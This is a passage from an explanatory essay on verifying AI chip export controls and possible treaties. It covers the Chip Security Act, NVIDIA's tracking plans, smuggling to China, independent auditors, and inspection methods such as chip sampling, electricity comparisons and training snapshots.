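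The Act would require less than its supporters suggest when they talk of tagging every chip. An amendment text from the U.S. House (2025) gives the Commerce Department a year to require that covered chips have a mechanism that "permits location verification" before they are exported. An earlier version, the U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would accept periodic audits at the buyer's site, or certificates from an American company in secure control of the chips, instead of a test using landmark servers. If the final law keeps these options, its effect will depend largely on which of them the Commerce Department accepts. An audit that relies on labels would fit the draft's description, but a warehouse full of replicas would pass it.

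NVIDIA's public line was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware", and in March 2026 its industry association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, says NVIDIA staff told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm his account. The company now plans to impose a location tool on its own customers, which makes the claim that checks are infeasible hard to maintain.

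NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December that people are smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a new compliance chief will answer to Huang and the board. NVIDIA has also made its monitoring programme a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in South-East Asia, according to a report cited in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware).

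The objection about backdoors has some force, but less against a simple location test than against other designs. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign group's defence of the bill, quotes a clause stating that nothing in the bill requires "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It also argues that a test using landmark servers protects privacy. That argument is reasonable if the chip sends only a signed answer. A program that collects detailed data from servers gives NVIDIA, and perhaps the American government, far more information about a foreign company's business. Any software that listens for outside messages also gives hackers another target, so outside experts should be able to inspect it.

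Honest buyers will bear some of the burden. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He worried that the new licence rules could end up "vilifying an entire region", although he was willing to use Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. Location checks could reduce the burden if officials replaced some paperwork with them, but so far the requirements are accumulating.

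### Who could make a finding

As long as the controls remain national, American officials and courts decide whether anyone has broken them. A missing GPU may be enough reason for BIS to hold up a buyer's next shipment, but prosecutors have to satisfy a court to get a conviction. China has no reason to accept either decision, since it rejects sanctions that the UN Security Council hasn't authorised.

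The evidence would also come mainly from interested parties. The United States is China's rival and decides which Chinese buyers get licences. NVIDIA sells the GPUs, holds the sales records, issues the certificates used in attestation and runs the location tool. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS accredit independent auditors, which it does not yet do. This would reduce the reliance on NVIDIA, but the auditors would still apply American rules and would have no right to enter a Chinese data centre.

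A treaty would first need a rule both countries accept, such as a limit on the computing power used to train any one AI model. Each side would have to declare its chips, including those that Chinese companies make, which don't appear in NVIDIA's records. Inspectors could then count the chips and check their identifiers, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) adds short-notice visits to random samples of chips, and the right to interview staff and collect tips.

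A sample of declared chips can't reveal undeclared ones. Avellar and Grunewald recall that nuclear inspectors in Iraq concentrated on declared facilities and failed to detect a secret weapons programme. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests comparing a data centre's electricity use with what its declared chips should need. An extra 1,000 H100s would draw about 0.7 megawatts, which inspectors might notice in a 5-megawatt building but probably not in a 500-megawatt one. Inspectors would also need other ways to find buildings that a state hadn't declared.

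If the treaty limited training, inspectors would also have to establish what the chips had been used for. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calculates how many chips to sample if each one occasionally stores a snapshot of the model it is training. This calculation resembles the one for missing GPUs, but also accounts for the chance that a chip was used in the training and stored no snapshot.

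Someone would still have to decide what the evidence proved. If a treaty body did this, it would need a mandate that no single member could cancel, since Russia ended the UN panel on North Korea with one veto. It would also need its own technical staff to check the chipmakers' answers. To avoid the kind of doubt that surrounded Iran's silence in the Yemen case, the treaty could make refusing an inspection a breach in itself.
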